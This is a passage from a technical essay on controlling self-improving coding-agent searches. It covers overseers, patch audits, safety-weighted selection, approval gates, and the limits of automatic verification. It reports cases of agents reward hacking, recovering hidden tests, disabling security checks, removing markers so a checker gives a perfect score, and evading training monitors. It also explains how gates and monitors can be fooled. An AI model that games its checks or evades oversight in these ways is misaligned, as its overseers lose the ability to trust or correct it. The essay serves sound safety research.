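SICA's overseer is a second language model that checks on a running agent and can cancel it. It reviews the agent's behaviour rather than patches. Robeyns and colleagues give it a shortened tree of the active agents and sub-agents, with their messages and tool calls. Its prompt requires at least one warning before a cancellation and advises cancelling sparingly, because a replacement often has to start from scratch.

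The overseer's prompt is mainly about loops, stalls and drift from the task. Robeyns and colleagues publish a sample judgement in which the overseer cancels a sub-agent that kept looping while trying to install a program. They suggest operators could add other grounds for cancellation and run the overseer on a different model from the agent's. They do not report how often the overseer detects misbehaviour of any kind, so readers cannot compare its performance with Luna's.

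An overseer of this kind would probably miss the edit that hard-codes the accuracy at 1.0, because the agent's behaviour would look normal. For each file edit, the published sample trace shows the name of the editing tool, the time it took and whether it succeeded, but not the new code. Watching the agent also cannot reveal code that stays dormant during the run, such as a line that acts only when the agent has internet access. An auditor could notice both by reading the patch.

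Other problems leave no trace in the patch. Roesner and Kohno discovered from the records of a run that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recovered hidden tests from a project's version history. The model had used ordinary commands and had no need to change its harness, so an audit of code changes would not have caught it. Such an audit would also miss a background process that an agent leaves running in its container.

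An inherited instruction can also look more reasonable than the behaviour it causes. In experiments with deliberately corrupted benchmarks, Roesner and Kohno found that SICA, running on Sonnet 4.5, had instructed itself to allow for switching off a standard security check when needed. The resulting agent switched the check off in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks, although none of the tasks required this. A reader of the patch might have accepted the instruction because it was conditional. During the search, however, the agent revising SICA's code had already flagged the unconditional behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed returning to conditional guidance.

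In SICA, a committee of three model reviewers, each with a different prompt, considers every modification before the agent implements it. The committee let this instruction through. When a correction was proposed, it asked only for simpler guidance, so the instruction survived into the final agent. In runs with another model, Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed switching off the check unconditionally because doing so improved the benchmark score. Their objections concerned complexity and testing, not security. Asking the auditor about harness tampering might not have helped, since an agent can write insecure programs even when the search runs, scores and records it correctly. Inherited code therefore needs a security review as well as an audit for tampering.

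Auditing one iteration at a time can also miss tampering that is split across generations. Suppose one generation adds an optional setting that overrides the saved score, and a descendant turns it on twenty generations later in a different file. Each edit could look harmless by itself, and an auditor that sees only the files changed in the latest iteration might never see the two together. Before a variant becomes a parent, the auditor should also compare its complete code with the starting agent's.

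Variants could not interfere with Luna, because Wang and colleagues ran it on published records after the searches had ended. SICA's overseer is part of the code that the agents may edit, so a live monitor of this kind would have to run outside the harness to be equally independent. Robeyns and colleagues are confident in observation only for systems with fixed weights, and consider it clearly inadequate on its own if a search also retrains its model. Auditing patches would presumably be even less adequate in that case, because the changes to the weights would not appear in any patch.

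## Putting safety measurements into the selection objective

An audit can find a harmful change after an agent has made it, but the search will keep producing similar changes if they help variants score well. The DGM picks parents by benchmark score and number of children, and SICA's utility score adds only cost and speed to benchmark performance. In either system, a variant that solves more tasks by taking dangerous shortcuts gains an advantage. Researchers can reduce that advantage by measuring how safely each variant works and using the result to help choose parents.

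### Four ways to combine skill and safety

Suppose the evaluator records a violation whenever a variant breaks a safety rule during a task, for instance by deleting files outside its working folder. Variant A solves 50% of its tasks and commits a violation on 8% of them. Variant B solves 44% and commits a violation on 1%.

A weighted penalty turns the two measurements into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{solved} - k \times \text{violations}$$

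The number *k* sets how many solved tasks cancel out one violation. At *k* = 0.5, A wins by 46 points to 43.5. At *k* = 1, B wins by 43 to 42. A is six points ahead on solved tasks and seven points worse on violations, so the two tie at *k* = 6/7, or about 0.86. No experiment can determine the right *k*, because it depends on how much harm a violation does. A penalty also lets a variant make up for more violations by solving more tasks. At *k* = 1, a later variant that solved 60% of its tasks with violations on 15% would score 45 and beat B.

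A hard threshold rejects every variant whose violation rate exceeds a limit and ranks the rest by skill. Researchers can use it to decide which variants may become parents. Safety-first ranking orders variants by violation rate and uses skill only to break ties. The fourth method keeps every variant that no other variant beats on both measures, a group known as the Pareto front, without ranking them.

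Two more variants make the differences clearer. C solves 40% of its tasks and commits violations on 3%. D does nothing, so it solves no tasks and commits no violations.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted penalty, k = 0.5 | A, then B, C, D |
| Weighted penalty, k = 1 | B, then A, C, D |
| Threshold of 5% | B, then C, D; A rejected |
| Safety ranked first | D, then B, C, A |
| Pareto front | A, B and D kept; C dropped, because B beats it on both |

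An idle agent commits no violations, so it wins when safety is ranked first and keeps a place on the Pareto front until a variant that solves some tasks also has a clean record. Both methods therefore need to require a minimum level of skill. Ranking safety first has two further weaknesses. Variants rarely tie exactly at a nonzero violation rate on a long test, so skill hardly affects the ranking, and on a short test one unlucky violation can decide it. Grouping the rates into bands, such as below 1% and 1% to 5%, would help with both problems.

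Keeping a Pareto front postpones the choice between skill and safety, since the controller still has to pick a parent from the variants it keeps. But it preserves more options. If a descendant of B later solves as many tasks as A, the search benefits from having kept B, even if the researchers preferred A at the time.

In a search that draws its parents at random, a slightly higher score has little effect. If the DGM used the penalised score in its selection formula, with k = 1 and no children yet for either variant, B would be about 7% more likely than A to become the next parent. With k = 5, B would be about 14 times as likely. A threshold has the same effect under any selection formula, because a rejected variant has no chance of selection.

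### Separating selection from self-editing

Even a strict penalty may fail to make a search safer, because selection only decides which variants have children, and the edits that create those children may make violations more common. An equation that George Price developed for biology around 1970 separates the effect of selection from the effect of the edits.

Let *z* be a variant's violation rate and *w* its number of children, which biologists call its fitness. Let Δz be the average violation rate of its children minus its own. A bar and E both mean an average over all the parents, including those with no children. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if variants with higher violation rates tend to have more children.

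A parent with three children counts three times in the children's average, which is therefore E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the parents' average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives the Price equation:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of self-editing. Biologists call the second term transmission.

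Suppose A and B are the only parents, their violation rates average 4.5%, and each round of self-editing adds one percentage point to a child's rate. The table compares a search that favours skill, in which A has three children and B has one, with a search that penalises violations enough that A has one child and B has three.

| | Skill only | Violations penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Children of A and B | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
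| Selection term | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| Self-editing term | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Sum, divided by the average of two children | +2.75 | −0.75 |
| Children's average violation rate | 7.25% | 3.75% |

With the penalty, selection outweighs the damage from self-editing, but this may not last. Selection depends on differences between variants, so once every parent has the same violation rate, the covariance is zero and the rate rises by one point per generation, however large the penalty. The biologist Steven Frank notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) that selection and transmission often push a trait in opposite directions.

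Critics dismiss the equation as a tautology because it is exact. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it only rewrites the total change in another form, but considers the separation useful. He also notes that it lacks the information needed to follow a population over several generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise values it more as a general theory of selection than as a way to predict change.

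In a self-improvement search, the equation is most useful for diagnosing why the violation rate is rising. Researchers can calculate both terms from a lineage log that includes violation rates. If the selection term is raising the rate, the score rewards violations and researchers should change the objective. If the self-editing term is raising it, they should look at the instructions and materials that guide the edits.

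Short tests can distort this diagnosis. A controller that favours low violation rates will pick some parents whose rates were low by luck. Their children will usually be less lucky and seem worse, even if their code is just as safe. Self-editing then appears to have caused a decline that is really an error in the parents' measurements. Measuring the parents again on fresh tasks after selection avoids this.

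Selection can change a trait that nobody measures if the trait covaries with fitness. For example, variants that skip a check before running destructive commands may finish more tasks within the time limit and have more children, so violations increase. In another search, variants that check their work may solve more tasks and also make fewer false claims, so selecting for skill makes false claims less common. Self-editing can also increase or decrease either trait, as can chance when a few parents produce most of the children. Safety can therefore change even when it is left out of the objective, and the published evidence includes changes in both directions.

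### Reward hacking fell along one lineage

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search that improves AI research agents. An outer agent rewrites an inner agent's code. The new inner agent works on a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and the search keeps the rewrite only if the new agent's grade is the best so far. In the main run, a research agent built by human engineers did all the rewriting, so the improved agents did not edit themselves, unlike agents in the DGM.

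While working on a task, the inner agent sees only a public score. The evaluator then scores the finished solution on private data, and the agent's grade is the average of these private scores over all the tasks. Exploiting a quirk of the public score does not raise the agent's grade unless the private score has the same quirk. Grading on separate data affected many decisions. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

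The main run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The researchers then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task the search had not used, writing fast programs for graphics processors. They chose 38 pairs, each a program and an AI model whose training could use it. The agent saw only the program's speed in isolation. A pair counted as a hack if the program ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but, during training, either kept less than half of that speedup or crashed.

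| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent after 85 steps | 32% | 12 |
| Agent built by human engineers | 39% | 15 |

The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four other benchmarks, so the decline did not come with a loss of general skill.

The sample is small. If the 38 pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fall from 55% to 32% would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points, but they probably aren't, since they share programs and training settings. All the tested agents come from a single run, so another run might produce a different trend. As in SpecBench, the test counts honest failures along with deliberate exploits. For example, an agent may write a program that is slow during training because it never had the chance to try it there.

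Srikanth and colleagues caution that these rates do not show which rewrites caused the change. They suggest that some added safeguards may explain it. One is an instruction, included whenever the final agent writes code, that a private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. Another is a rule against choosing solutions with lucky high scores, but the researchers replayed it on finished runs and found that it had never changed a choice.

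A third change is a patch for a fault in one task's private scoring script, which failed on every test case if a single case crashed it. Srikanth and colleagues observe that the search repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. However, the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect its own private scoring, and it may have raised the agent's grade above those of rivals still affected by the fault.

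The Price equation suggests how an unscored trait could improve here. Agents that optimize for misleading public scores tend to do worse on private data, so selection by private grade would reduce reward hacking even though nobody measured it. The added instruction would instead have acted through the edits. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Safety fell in other self-evolving agents

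*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite trend. The researchers tested agents that change their workflow, memory, tools or model weights, and compared several of them before and after the changes.

The workflow experiment is closest to a self-improvement search. Over 20 iterations, AFlow rearranged the calls to a fixed language model to improve results on short programming problems. The researchers then gave the first workflow and the best one the same requests for harmful code, none of which the search had used.

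In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Its model's weights stayed the same, but the strategies became part of its prompt. As a simple remedy, the researchers also tried telling the AFlow step that picks the final answer to pay attention to safety, and telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions.

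| System and measure | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| SE-Agent: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The AFlow result is striking because the final workflow, which generates three answers and picks one, looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step sometimes selected a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. If each of the three answers independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow picked a refusal only when all three were refusals, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. This is close to the measured rate of 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence because three attempts at the same request tend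 to have the same outcome.

An audit for harness tampering would probably not flag a step that picks the best of three answers. Only a test of the agent's behaviour is likely to reveal this kind of change.

In another memory experiment, a simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A search that tested safety only every 20 generations could miss such a change until many descendants had inherited it.

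The tool experiments measure how vulnerable agents are, but they cannot show a decline in safety because they have no earlier measurement. Across eight models and 25 cases, agents that created a tool for one task and reused it for a second acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. That model's refusal rate rose to 69.0% when it was instructed to assess safety first.

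Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated. Unlike the code searches, this training changed the models' weights. Safety fell in every model trained this way, and the decline was gradual in two models that the researchers tested every ten steps. Extra safety training raised one model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. These results suggest that a search that retrains its model might lose safety without leaving any harmful code to find, but they are not evidence about searches that keep the weights fixed.

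These findings are consistent with the AIDE² result because the two studies measured different things. Reward hacking can lower a private score, so selecting for that score would tend to reduce it. Selecting for scores on ordinary programming benchmarks would not tend to preserve refusals of harmful requests, because refusing doesn't raise those scores. Neither study tested this explanation by running the same search with and without a safety measurement in the objective.

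### When a safety score becomes a target

The main objection to scoring safety is that a search may produce agents that score higher without being safer, a problem researchers often call Goodhart's law. This happened in the DGM, where a variant earned a perfect score for avoiding made-up tool calls by removing the markers that the checker needed. A search with a flawed safety score can be worse than one with no safety score, because it produces unsafe agents with good safety records.

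The four methods differ in how strongly they reward an agent for disabling the detector. Under a threshold, a variant that already meets the limit gains nothing from a lower measured rate. A weighted penalty rewards every reduction. If safety is ranked first, a variant with a false zero outranks every variant with a higher measured rate, however skilled. On the Pareto front, a variant that has disabled the detector keeps its place until another variant matches its measured rate of zero with at least as much skill.

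A common reply is to divide the safety tests into one group that influences selection and another that researchers use only to check the result. If violations fall on the first group but not on the second, the search has probably adapted to the tests. Both studies above could reveal a change in behaviour because they included tests that played no part in selection, namely the graphics programs in AIDE² and the harmful requests in the AFlow experiment.

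This works only if researchers rarely act on the results of the separate tests. Suppose a laboratory checks each finished search with 60 trials and starts a new search if it sees a violation. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% has about a 30% chance of passing. If every search produced such an agent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of five passed. Repeating the search this way selects for agents that pass the check without making any of them safer.

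### Penalties for detected hacking during training

Training experiments show another limit to this reply. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming tasks with a loophole it could exploit for reward. A monitor reduced the reward when it detected reward hacking. The monitor was either a probe, which is a small program that reads the trained model's internal activity, or another language model acting as a judge.

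With straightforward penalties, most of the ten training runs for each monitor still ended in reward hacking, because the model learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Artificial monitors that made errors at random matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn.

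Weak penalties did little to reduce hacking, while strong ones suppressed more of it but increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. On a medical advice task, combining easier training problems, more sensitive monitors and other changes reduced hacking to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On a biography-writing task, the improved judge eliminated hacking, but the improved probe barely reduced it. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the tasks and rewards.

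Wong and colleagues also tested three judges that had played no part in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used for training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the other judges fell by between 30% and 34%. The other judges shared some of the first judge's weaknesses. The researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might have kept accuracy from falling. Even so, a separate safety test should use a different method from the selection test. A laboratory that selects with a language model's judgements could check the winner by recording which files and addresses it used.

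*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* changed a model's weights, so its results apply to code searches only by extrapolation. Training adjusts the weights after every batch, and the longer runs scored about 100,000 answers. A code search may score only 80 variants, so it has far fewer chances to find a monitor's weaknesses by trial and error. But the model that edits the code can read its predecessors' results and reason about what would improve them. The DGM variant with the perfect score needed only two modifications to reach it.

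Penalties may work better when researchers first close the loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes training two large models with a reward of zero for any programming attempt that a grader confirmed had used an outside or leaked solution. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. Before training, the developers had repaired the tasks until another agent searching for exploits found no more. The low rate therefore reflects both the repairs and the penalty, and it excludes any hacks the grader missed.

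For some tasks, the Xiaomi team multiplied the test result by one score for the quality of the solution and another for the agent's behaviour. An attempt therefore scores zero if it fails the test or if its behaviour score is zero. But multiplication isn't always stricter than a penalty. Multiplying each variant's share of solved tasks by its share of tasks without violations gives 46.0% for A and 43.6% for B, so A would still rank above B.

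### The cost of measuring rare harms

Every method above needs an estimate of how often a variant does harm, and the most serious harms may be too rare to appear in a test. If a variant commits a violation with probability *p* on each independent trial, it has a chance of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> of completing *n* trials without one. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. For 300 trials:

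$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

An agent that completes 300 trials without a violation could still have a violation rate of about 1%, or about 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. When a long test finds no violations, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

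| Trials without a violation | Highest compatible rate | Total trials for 80 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 240,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.4 million |

At an assumed $1 per trial, testing each of 80 variants 3,000 times would cost $240,000, about eleven times as much as the DGM's whole SWE-bench run.

A record with no violations is less reassuring when it was used to select the variant. If all 80 variants had a true violation rate of 1%, about four would complete 300 trials without a violation by chance, and a controller that ranked safety first would choose one of them. The 95% limit holds only for a variant chosen before the test, so the selected variant needs a fresh set of trials.

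The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 300 tasks, because a variant that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. If every repeat had the same outcome, the test would amount to 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

A laboratory can reduce the amount of testing by giving every variant a short test and only the finalists a long one. The short test can still detect large differences. In 60 trials, A would commit at least one violation more than 99% of the time, while B would commit none about 55% of the time. But rare harms would go unnoticed until the long test, and by then most of the archive might carry the code that causes them.

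Tests designed to provoke harm need fewer trials to compare two variants. The decline in AFlow was easy to see because every request in the test was harmful. But such tests can't measure how often a variant would cause harm in ordinary use, where harmful requests may be rare and the dangerous situations may be ones the designers didn't think to include.

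## Deciding which variants may reproduce, and who approves

A safety score can make a dangerous variant less likely to become a parent, but the DGM has almost no way to bar one altogether. Any variant that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, and every archived variant keeps some chance of being selected as a parent.

A variant with a small chance of selection in each draw can still be likely to reproduce over a long run. Suppose a variant with a harmful edit solves 30% of its tasks and has no children, which gives it a weight of 0.12 in the DGM's formula. If the weights of all the archived agents add up to 6, it has a 2% chance of selection in each draw. Its chance of becoming a parent at least once in the next 40 draws is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%.

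No variant in the DGM search had to wait for a person's approval. Zhang and colleagues list human oversight among their precautions in the DGM paper's abstract, but they write in an appendix that the search evaluated modifications "without any human intervention". Both statements can be true, because the researchers oversaw the search by monitoring scores and code changes. They leave the future role of people open, and their suggestions include making oversight part of the objective and training models to judge on people's behalf.

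### Four separate permissions

A stricter search would grant four permissions separately.

| Permission | What the variant can then do | What the decision should rest on |
|---|---|---|
| To run | Execute inside a sandbox | Whether the sandbox can contain it |
| To stay on file | Nothing, since only researchers can open the file | Whether the record is complete |
| To reproduce | Pass its code to new variants | Its complete code, its ancestry and its behaviour in tests |
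| To be deployed | Act on real files, accounts and people | Tests under the permissions it will have in use |

A harmful variant is worth keeping as evidence, so storing a variant should be easy even though getting approval for it to reproduce should be hard. In the DGM, Zhang and colleagues withheld only deployment, by not using the evolved agents in real development work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides the life of a model into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. These stages govern where a model may work. A self-improvement search also needs a rule about which variants may have successors.

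OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base model, which is like refusing to deploy a variant in a search and returning to its ancestor for the next attempt.

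### A stricter gate

The following procedure combines controls from several systems. It is a design, untested as a whole.

1. The controller runs the new variant in one sandbox and scores it in another.
2. The controller places the patch, scores and logs in quarantine, where no agent can read them and the parent-selection program cannot draw from them.
3. Automatic checks reject a variant that changed a protected file, exceeded a safety threshold or scored differently with a clean copy of the evaluator.
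4. An approver compares the variant's complete code with that of its last approved ancestor, then accepts it, rejects it or orders more tests. If nobody decides, the variant stays in quarantine.
5. The log records the approver, the time and a fingerprint of the approved code. The controller checks this fingerprint each time it uses the variant as a parent.
6. If anyone later finds a fault, the controller suspends the variant and all its descendants until an approver has cleared each one.

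The quarantine has to cover a rejected variant's logs as well as its code. Agents in Hyperagents and the MGM learn from the records of earlier attempts, so a rejected variant whose logs stayed available could influence the next generation without being its parent.

If the approver does not respond, the variant should not be allowed to reproduce. OpenAI applies a similar default to alarms. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

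A search can continue while new variants await approval. The DGM produced a variant about every four hours on SWE-bench, and its controller could have drawn parents from the approved part of the archive in the meantime. Delays would set back a search like SICA more, because it always builds on the best agent so far and would have to wait or continue from an older, weaker one.

### Withdrawing descendants

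Removing a faulty variant from the archive doesn't remove its children, which already have copies of its code. The controller has to find every descendant, which it can do if each variant's log entry includes its parent.

Before that, researchers have to find where the fault began. If every variant after the original mistake still has the fault, they can test the variant in the middle of the lineage, discard the half that cannot contain the origin, and repeat. A lineage of 40 steps then needs about six tests. The method can fail if some descendants lost the fault and others acquired it again.

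Variants can inherit ideas and notes as well as code. An MGM agent may have copied an idea from an attempt in another lineage, so the log should also record which records each variant read. If a Hyperagents variant is withdrawn, any notes it left in shared memory should be treated the same way as its code.

Withdrawing approval from a variant can set a search back badly if many later variants descend from it. Zhang and colleagues single out node 24, the DGM variant that introduced string replacement, and describe "an explosion of innovations" built on it. If someone had found a serious fault in node 24 near the end of the run, the controller would have had to suspend much of the run's best work, and researchers would have been tempted to decide that the fault was harmless.

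Repair sometimes takes less work. If the fault is confined to a few lines of code, researchers can remove those lines from each descendant, rescore it and submit it for new approval. This is harder when later code depends on the faulty part, or when nobody is sure how far the fault extends.

### Faults that survive on clean benchmarks

Approving the latest change is not enough, because most of a variant's code comes from its ancestors. Experiments by Roesner and Kohno suggest that continued evolution on good tasks often fails to remove what earlier reviews missed.

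The researchers took one agent from each of three systems. All three agents had acquired an unsafe coding habit from a corrupted benchmark. The researchers let each one evolve for another four to ten generations under four conditions, then gave it ten ordinary tasks three times each. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were unsafe.

| Benchmark during the extra generations | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
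|---|---|---|---|
| The same corrupted benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because the agents lost no points for the habit. The security benchmark included a task related to the fault, but the agents could sometimes pass it and keep the habit, so the benchmark selected only weakly against it.

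Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the fault helped much, and even then some agents kept part of the fault in their code. The Hyperagents agent deleted the unsafe instruction. SICA's agent kept a milder version of it, although all 30 of its solutions were safe. The DGM agent developed a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it in some solutions. An agent can therefore pass a behavioural test while its code still contains the cause of the earlier failures, and its descendants may inherit that cause.

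The experiment tested only one agent from each system and one kind of fault. Roesner and Kohno also altered the DGM's instruction step, so the DGM results do not describe the released version. Still, the findings are a good reason not to clear a suspect lineage just because its recent scores are clean. If a laboratory learns that a benchmark was corrupted, it should withdraw every variant that evolved on that benchmark and restart from an ancestor that predates its use.

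### Approval by language models

A laboratory could have language models approve the changes. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness while it does ordinary work. The agent has a single lineage, and no benchmark determines which version survives. A change to its core code takes effect only after passing a review.

The program first runs fixed checks and computes a fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of language models then reviews the change against a constitution, a set of principles that the agent cannot delete. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot pass. The program computes the fingerprint again before saving the change, so an edit made during the review cancels the approval. In one of the owner's settings, another reviewer examines the change in the context of the whole codebase, a step that a cheaper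 setting omits.

The longest-running public copy of the agent, called Hope, had been active for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had submitted 1,522 self-edits for review and saved 1,085 changes to itself. The panel's recent block rate was 63.5%, but this rate does not measure how many of the blocked edits were faulty or how many faulty edits got through.

An agent can weaken such a gate by resubmitting rejected edits. Suppose a faulty edit has a 20% chance of passing each review, and the agent may submit slightly different versions until one passes. In five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. The gate should therefore count earlier rejections of similar edits and send repeatedly rejected ones to a person.

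Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. If both treat a dangerous shortcut as normal, adding more reviewers of the same kind will not help. Reviewers from different developers may share fewer blind spots, but models trained on much the same public code could still make the same mistake.

Pressure to improve the score can also affect a dedicated security reviewer. Roesner and Kohno added one to SICA's committee and told it to veto unsafe proposals. In the first generation, the reviewer accepted the argument that the unsafe practice was limited to tests, and half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were then unsafe. In the next generation, it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial with one model. They suggest giving security review a veto that the program enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

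When a panel makes a mistake, Ouroboros can return to an earlier version that passed review. This rollback is quick because it needs no new review, but it restores safe code only if the earlier review was correct.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

Better reviewers would make fewer mistakes, but mathematics also limits what any automatic gate can guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as programs. Let J(p) be the true score of agent *p*, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V(p, q) equals 1 if it approves replacing *p* with *q*, and 0 if it refuses.

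A sound gate approves only real improvements, and a complete gate approves all of them:

$$\text{Sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p)$$

$$\text{Complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

The theorem is that no automatic gate can be both. It rests on four assumptions. The gate is a program that always finishes and gives a verdict. The agents can be any programs, with no limit on how long they run. The true score depends only on what an agent does, and at least one possible agent scores higher than another. The guarantee must hold for every possible pair of agents.

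For the proof, let an agent score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent *p* outputs 0. Now consider a candidate *q* that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the gate approves *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate refuses *q*, then *q* scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

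Moser and colleagues show that several obvious remedies fail. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals faces the same limit, even if it can read the code of the program that generates them. Random decisions do not help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair. Hiding the gate makes it harder for an agent to construct the troublesome candidate, but that candidate still exists.

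The practical consequences are milder than they may sound. A gate that refuses every variant is sound, because it never approves a bad one, and a laboratory concerned with safety can accept missing some improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof for every change, so it makes no bad changes but misses infinitely many good ones.

Limits on time and on the number of proposals also restore the guarantee. If each agent must finish within T steps, and the search fixes the number of proposals and limits the time for generating each, the gate can run them all and compare the results. The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than T steps.

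Real searches have such limits, but the restored guarantee covers only the score that the gate computes under them. In practice, a controller only estimates that score, using a sample of tasks and a language model whose answers vary.

Repeated approvals can still make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which each scores higher than the previous one under a time limit but lower without one. With six tasks, their construction gives the following results.

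| Agent | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update loses two slow solutions and gains one fast one, and it passes the gate every time because the gate's evaluation cannot detect the slow solutions. This can happen without any agent deceiving anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the loss. Comparing each new agent with the starting agent, as well as with its parent, would then show how much the lineage had lost overall.

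The theorem does not apply to a gate that uses a person's judgement, because a person is not a program that always returns a computable verdict. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop, though it does not show that people are reliable.

### What a person approves

A reviewer needs to see the variant's complete code, with changes since its last approved ancestor marked, along with the purpose of those changes, the test results and any warnings from automatic auditors. The results should come from the evaluator, not the variant. The agent's descriptions can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. In the DGM's experiment on made-up tool calls, a code comment described the removal of the safety markers as a format change.

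An agent can also influence what its reviewers read. Some of Hope's reviews of its own code were failing because the material was too long for the model, so Hope rewrote the program that assembled the material to prioritize the files most closely connected to the rest of the code. This was a sensible repair, but reviewers may now be less likely to see a fault in a little-used file. A laboratory should keep the program that prepares reviews outside the code that agents can edit.

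The reviewer can approve a single change, a lineage or a whole run.

| What the person approves | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One change | An obvious fault, before any variant inherits it | Faults split across generations, and unsafe habits from earlier ancestors |
| A lineage | The combined effect of all the changes that survive in the code | Details, if there is too much code to read carefully |
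| A run | A weak sandbox, a flawed evaluator or missing limits | Faults in particular variants that arise later |

Approving a lineage takes less reading than approving every patch in it if later changes have overwritten earlier ones. For example, when three generations rewrite the same tool, the reviewer needs to read only the final version. The reviewer should compare the lineage's final version with the last version that someone reviewed in full, because approving patches separately is not the same as reviewing the whole.

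### The cost and errors of human review

Reading 80 variants at 30 minutes each takes 40 hours, about one working week. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost $4,000, less than a fifth of the $22,000 that the DGM's SWE-bench run cost. A laboratory that can fund such a run can usually pay someone to read its code as well.

The reviewer could also skip variants that aren't eligible to become parents. Only about half of those in the DGM's run were eligible, and reviewing those 41 would take about 20 hours. Reviewing a variant only once the controller selects it as a parent would save more time, since some are never selected.

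Larger searches soon exceed one person's capacity. At half an hour each, a thousand variants would take 500 hours, and Hope's 1,085 changes would have required more than three hours of reading every day for 161 days.

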